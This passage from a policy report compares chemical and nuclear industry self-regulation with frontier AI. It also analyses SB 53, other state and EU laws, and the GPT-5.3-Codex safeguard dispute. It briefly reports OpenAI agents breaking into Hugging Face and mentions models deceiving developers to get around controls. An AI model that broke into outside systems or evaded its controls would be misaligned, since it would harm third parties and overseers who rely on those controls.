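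Joseph Rees, a political scientist who wrote a book on the institute, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It is the most persuasive example of self-regulation, but its effect is one of the hardest to test statistically, and harder to prove than the results for chemical plants. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries almost every company joins such a programme at the same time, which leaves no outsiders for comparison. Safety might also have improved after Three Mile Island without the institute, because the accident alarmed both the regulator and the operators.

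### What separates the programmes that worked

Andrew King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties, and provide a forum for changing the rules. The nuclear case adds two more conditions, a shared reputation and low competition. The table applies all of these conditions to frontier AI.

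| Condition | Responsible Care before 2005 | Nuclear operators' institute | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent monitoring | Companies graded themselves | Regular inspections by peers | Close access for METR at Anthropic, less elsewhere |
| Sanctions | Expulsion, which the association never used | Poor ratings, insurance costs and referral to the regulator | Mainly bad publicity |
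| Shared reputation | Strong | Very strong | Partial |
| Credible threat of law | General fear of stricter rules | A regulator able to close plants | Laws behind some promises |
| Low cost relative to rivals | Varied by company | Usually, because competition was limited | No, for promises to stop or delay |

The list is a reasonable but unproven guide. It rests largely on the contrast between two industries that differ in many ways, and King and Lenox only hypothesize that sanctions are needed. The certification results support the view that monitoring isn't enough by itself, since Responsible Care added auditors without requiring a particular level of performance, and its results didn't measurably change.

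Shared reputation is a less reliable incentive than it looks. Jennifer Nash, who has studied industry codes of conduct, observes that trade associations impose them only in industries the public sees as dangerous or untrustworthy. But an association can also protect its industry's reputation through better publicity. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which tempts each company to leave the effort to others. The incentive is weaker still in AI, because customers can tell Claude from ChatGPT and may switch after an accident. A disaster severe enough to bring restrictions on every developer would give them a common interest, though they might recognise it too late.

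Sanctions matter most for the few companies that would otherwise refuse to cooperate. *Policing pollution*, the Criminology Research Council's Australian study of Responsible Care, argues that most companies may comply voluntarily only if somebody can force a minority of free riders to comply too. A single holdout could undermine Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' protections in the same way.

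Frontier AI has one advantage over the chemical industry because only a handful of companies build the most capable models, whereas the chemical association had about 180 members. Members of a small group can watch each other more easily, and one large member may care enough about the industry's reputation to bear more than its share of the cost. But the race models discussed earlier suggest that commitments are harder to keep when those few companies are close competitors.

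### Where the comparison breaks down

Chemical plants must report their emissions to a public register, so King and Lenox could check members' results without relying on the trade association. They warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no equivalent register, and nobody can total the risk a developer created last year the way they can total a plant's emissions. A safety score from the developer's own tests is a poor substitute.

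The nuclear model is also hard to copy. Operators ran similar plants and could learn from each other's mistakes without giving away a commercial advantage. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's training methods would learn trade secrets that OpenAI could use to compete. Independent evaluators such as METR avoid much of this problem, but they lack the operating experience that made nuclear inspectors credible to plant staff.

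King and Lenox point out that antitrust rules often limit how far companies in the same industry can punish each other for breaking a joint agreement. A trade association of AI developers might therefore need government permission to enforce a common delay, even if every member wanted the delay.

Researchers also have less time to study AI companies' commitments. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had 14 years of data on a programme whose basic codes changed little, while Anthropic published nine versions of its policy in under three years. By the time researchers could measure the effect of one version, both its text and the models it covered would be long out of date.

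## Laws that hold companies to their published frameworks

Since January 2026, California has been able to fine the largest AI developers for breaking their own safety policies, though it can't close an AI laboratory. Nuclear regulators could close a plant, which is partly why operators took their industry's own inspectors seriously.

### Enforcing a promise the state did not write

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires each large developer of frontier AI to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The law lets developers decide which tests are good enough and how much risk is too much, decisions the legislature would make under the usual approach to regulation. The state can then punish a developer that doesn't follow its own framework.

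*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report by a group of policy researchers, explains the reasoning behind this approach. Developers have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies get some power to check. The disclosures should also help lawmakers write better laws later. A California State Assembly analysis describes the approach as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024.

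*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

### SB 53 clause by clause

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), the full text of the law, defines two groups of companies. A frontier developer has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Both groups have duties, but the clause on fines names only large developers.

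The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify how well a safeguard should work. A developer could arguably meet the requirement on outside assessment by writing "we rarely use outside assessors".

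Developers must review their frameworks every year and publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of any material change. They don't have to give advance notice, and they can legally weaken a promise just before it applies. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before a release, which would still be lawful.

The clause on new models is stricter. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and outsiders' role in them by the time it releases a new model. The White House and Seoul promises had no such deadline. A system card published 22 days after release, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's was in 2025, would now break the law if the model were large enough to be covered. A loophole remains for releases that a company calls experimental, because the law exempts models shared primarily for development or evaluation.

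SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company overlooked the missing filters on its feedback platforms, would probably qualify for the exemption if the mistake was reasonable. Developers may redact their documents but must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later compare the redacted and full versions.

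Other reports go only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert the appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Starting in January 2027, the public will see annual totals that don't reveal which company had which incident.

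The definition of an incident is narrow, and most of its categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in.

OpenAI later asked California to close part of this gap. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wants the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for attempts to break into other companies' systems. Fortune (2026) notes that such safeguards are expensive and that OpenAI had already paid for substantial engineering work on its own. OpenAI has a selfish reason for the request, since a legal duty would make its rivals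 pay too, but this is also how a law can solve the collective action problem that voluntary promises leave open.

SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation of the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. Breaking the framework violates the law, so some reports of broken promises now have legal protection they lacked before. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who complained monthly updates. They must share the channel's reports with officers and directors every quarter, except those a complaint accuses. The definition of a protected employee doesn't mention contractors, such as the people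 who used Anthropic's unfiltered feedback platforms.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the fines, which depend on severity and are capped at $1 million per violation. Gallagher compares that cap with Anthropic's revenue, which was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. If an early release were worth $50 million and the chance of a successful case were 30%, the expected fine for one violation would be $300,000. The fine would have to be about $167 million to deter that release on its own. The law deters mostly through bad publicity, the risk that a lawsuit exposes internal records, and the possibility that a court counts many violations.

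### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

On 5 February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project soon alleged that OpenAI had violated its Preparedness Framework, and therefore SB 53, by leaving out safeguards against misalignment. The dispute depends on one row of a table in the framework.

In the version OpenAI published in April 2025, that row has one column for the risk and another for the safeguards. In the safeguards column, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and sets no further condition. In the risk column, it writes that models able to bypass its controls could undermine its handling of every other risk, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy here means the ability to carry out a long series of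 harmful actions without human direction.

OpenAI argued in its defence that this condition limits the safeguards to models with both abilities. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company wrote that it had only recently noticed the ambiguity and had to rely on substitute tests to judge the model's autonomy. It also conceded that it monitored internal use only after the activity had taken place, which would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards.

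Nolan reports that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found the wording unambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. It also doubted that the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

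The Midas Project has the better reading. If the safeguards column lists what OpenAI must do, a condition in the neighbouring column is an explanation, and OpenAI could easily have repeated it in the safeguards column. But the uncertainty predates the dispute. ailabwatch had already written, in a summary of the framework, that a High cybersecurity rating "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI breached the framework if it used the model internally on a large scale. OpenAI's reading is that the requirement has not yet been triggered, which rests on tests the company itself considers weak.

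Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but they are more cautious before imposing a penalty. SB 53 requires them to interpret the law itself liberally but has no rule for interpreting a company's framework. Vague drafting therefore helps a developer, because fewer acts clearly break its promise and it has a better defence if someone objects. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, argue that the framework doesn't guarantee any safeguard. If they are right, a legal duty to comply with it adds little.

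It is also unclear which document the law enforces. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* says it is the company's framework under SB 53, and describes the Preparedness Framework as OpenAI's own approach, which sometimes goes beyond the law. It is undated, so it doesn't show which text bound OpenAI in February. If the *Frontier Governance Framework* was already in force, OpenAI could have broken the Preparedness Framework without breaking the duty to comply. The ban on misleading statements might still apply, since it covers what a developer says about catastrophic risk in any document.

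California's Attorney General has apparently taken no public action on the allegation. His office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard. A ruling would help every developer and watchdog by showing how precisely a framework must be written for a court to enforce it.

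### New York, Illinois and the European Union

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as all built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus around this model, despite federal opposition to state laws, and lists further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and the maximum fine is higher, at $3 million for repeated violations.

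Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. California's SB 1047 had an audit provision, but Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that it was left out of SB 53. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, expects audits to return under the state's next governor. How much the Illinois audits achieve will depend on what the auditors test. In the chemical industry, audits of management systems made no measurable difference to pollution.

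The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. Companies may sign a code of practice that sets out one way to comply. Signatories write a framework, as in California, but they must also address particular risks and send regulators a report on each model. In its governance framework, OpenAI commits to deciding at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, and to drawing up a plan to correct any failure to follow the code. The European Commission can demand documents, test models itself and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the limit would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one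 violation.

| Law | What an outsider can verify | What the developer must report to officials | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Whether a framework exists, whether the developer justified changes, and whether a risk summary appeared by the release date | Incidents; risks from internal use | The Attorney General, if something prompts a case |
| New York, RAISE Act | Whether a framework exists | Incidents | State authorities |
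| Illinois, SB 315 | Whether a framework exists | Incidents | An independent auditor every year from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | The published summary of a framework | The framework, model reports and serious incidents | The Commission, which can test models |

All four laws make it easier to catch a developer that publishes nothing or publishes late, but members of the public still cannot confirm for themselves that a safeguard was running on a given day. They depend on an auditor, an official or an employee who has seen the evidence and is free to report it.

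### Laws against deceiving customers and investors

The Federal Trade Commission can act against a deceptive promise without an AI statute. The agency asks whether a company's claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. A false claim that a chatbot has certain protections fits this test well. A broken promise to pause internal research is a weaker case, because few customers choose a chatbot on that basis.

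The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It more often obtains an order that makes the voluntary promise binding on that company, and it can seek large penalties if the company violates the order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the agency accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order.

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The confirmation doesn't show that the FTC suspects any of them of breaking a particular safety promise.

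Securities law protects investors from false statements that would matter to their decisions. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have long been subject to the rules for listed companies, and Anthropic has been since it listed in November 2026. If its prospectus contained such a statement, investors could sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. For most later statements, they would have to show intent or recklessness. Courts also tend to dismiss claims based on vague assurances such as "We take safety seriously", so a company takes a much greater legal risk with a specific claim such as "these filters run on all our traffic".

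Investors can recover money only if the falsehood caused them a loss, which limits how well their lawsuits protect the public. A developer that secretly broke a promise to wait might make larger profits, and its shareholders would have no loss to recover until the truth came out. Even then the share price might not fall much, judging by the companies that missed their 2020 climate targets. The law also lets a company protect itself by warning investors in advance that it may not keep a promise, which is useful to outsiders but doesn't make the company more likely to keep it.

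### Will companies promise less?

The main objection to enforcing published promises is that companies will respond by making weaker ones. Before SB 53, an ambitious framework brought a developer good publicity at little legal risk. Now each detailed promise gives a developer another way to break the law, a risk it can almost entirely avoid by promising only to "consider appropriate measures."

Anthropic's response to the law supports the objection. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter rules, reports that the company endorsed SB 53 and then published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it just before the law took effect. The framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, whereas the Responsible Scaling Policy contained much more detailed commitments. For several months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic's filters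 were missing from its feedback platforms. Even if this broke the scaling policy, it may not have broken the compliance framework, which is the one California can enforce.

OpenAI's two documents differ in a similar way. The governance framework's top level for cyberattacks repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical almost word for word, but omits the promise to halt development at that level. Instead, OpenAI says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, and it decides what is acceptable. SB 53 may therefore not have covered the promise that mattered most when Astra reached Critical in 2026.

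This evidence shows that companies promise less in the text a court can enforce, but it doesn't show that the law made them promise less overall. OpenAI's voluntary framework still contains the promise to halt. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it had already given California a different document, so fear of fines is a poor explanation and competition is a better one. Companies had also begun to loosen their frameworks before SB 53 became law. OpenAI and Google, for example, added clauses about their rivals in the first half of 2025.

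Weaker promises can still be an improvement if companies keep them. If all safeguards are equally useful, a developer that promises seven and delivers all of them protects people more than one that promises ten and delivers six. Its framework is also more informative, because readers can rely on it. But weaker promises are no improvement if companies reduce the enforceable ones to almost nothing, and a law that lets companies choose every word can't prevent that.

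Lawmakers could prevent this by setting minimum content for the frameworks. OpenAI's governance framework, which also serves as its public summary under the EU code, covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, two risks that the code requires signatories to address. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't track either as a separate category. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, so the code has led it to cover the subject but hasn't yet produced a strong commitment. Lawmakers could go further and require companies to state a safeguard for each threshold, give advance notice of any change that weakens a promise, or use a single framework for both publicity and compliance.

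Gallagher thinks minimum standards matter more than audits. She writes that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the company designed it to be easy to pass. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, considers the law's open-endedness a possible strength, because the technology changes too fast for officials to define the best practice. Gallagher would have an independent body set the standards instead of companies or officials. In the United States, an independent board of experts writes accounting standards under a federal regulator's supervision. She cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for licensed private bodies, which do not exist yet, to do something similar for AI.

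### Proposals for a federal law

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI improves AI, and wider control over the pace of development. The first three would give officials and outsiders more evidence about whether developers follow their frameworks. The last two would replace promises to slow down with a duty that also binds competitors. He called the proposal an early outline, and it is not a bill before Congress.

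A federal law could also weaken the state laws. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025. In March 2026, by Gallagher's account, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws without requiring safety frameworks or independent checks in their place. By contrast, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, Amodei argues that states should remain free to go further in most areas and that compliance with AI legislation should not shield a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. SB 53 gives way wherever federal law overrides it, so if Congress overrode the state laws and put nothing in their place, American developers' frameworks would be largely voluntary again.
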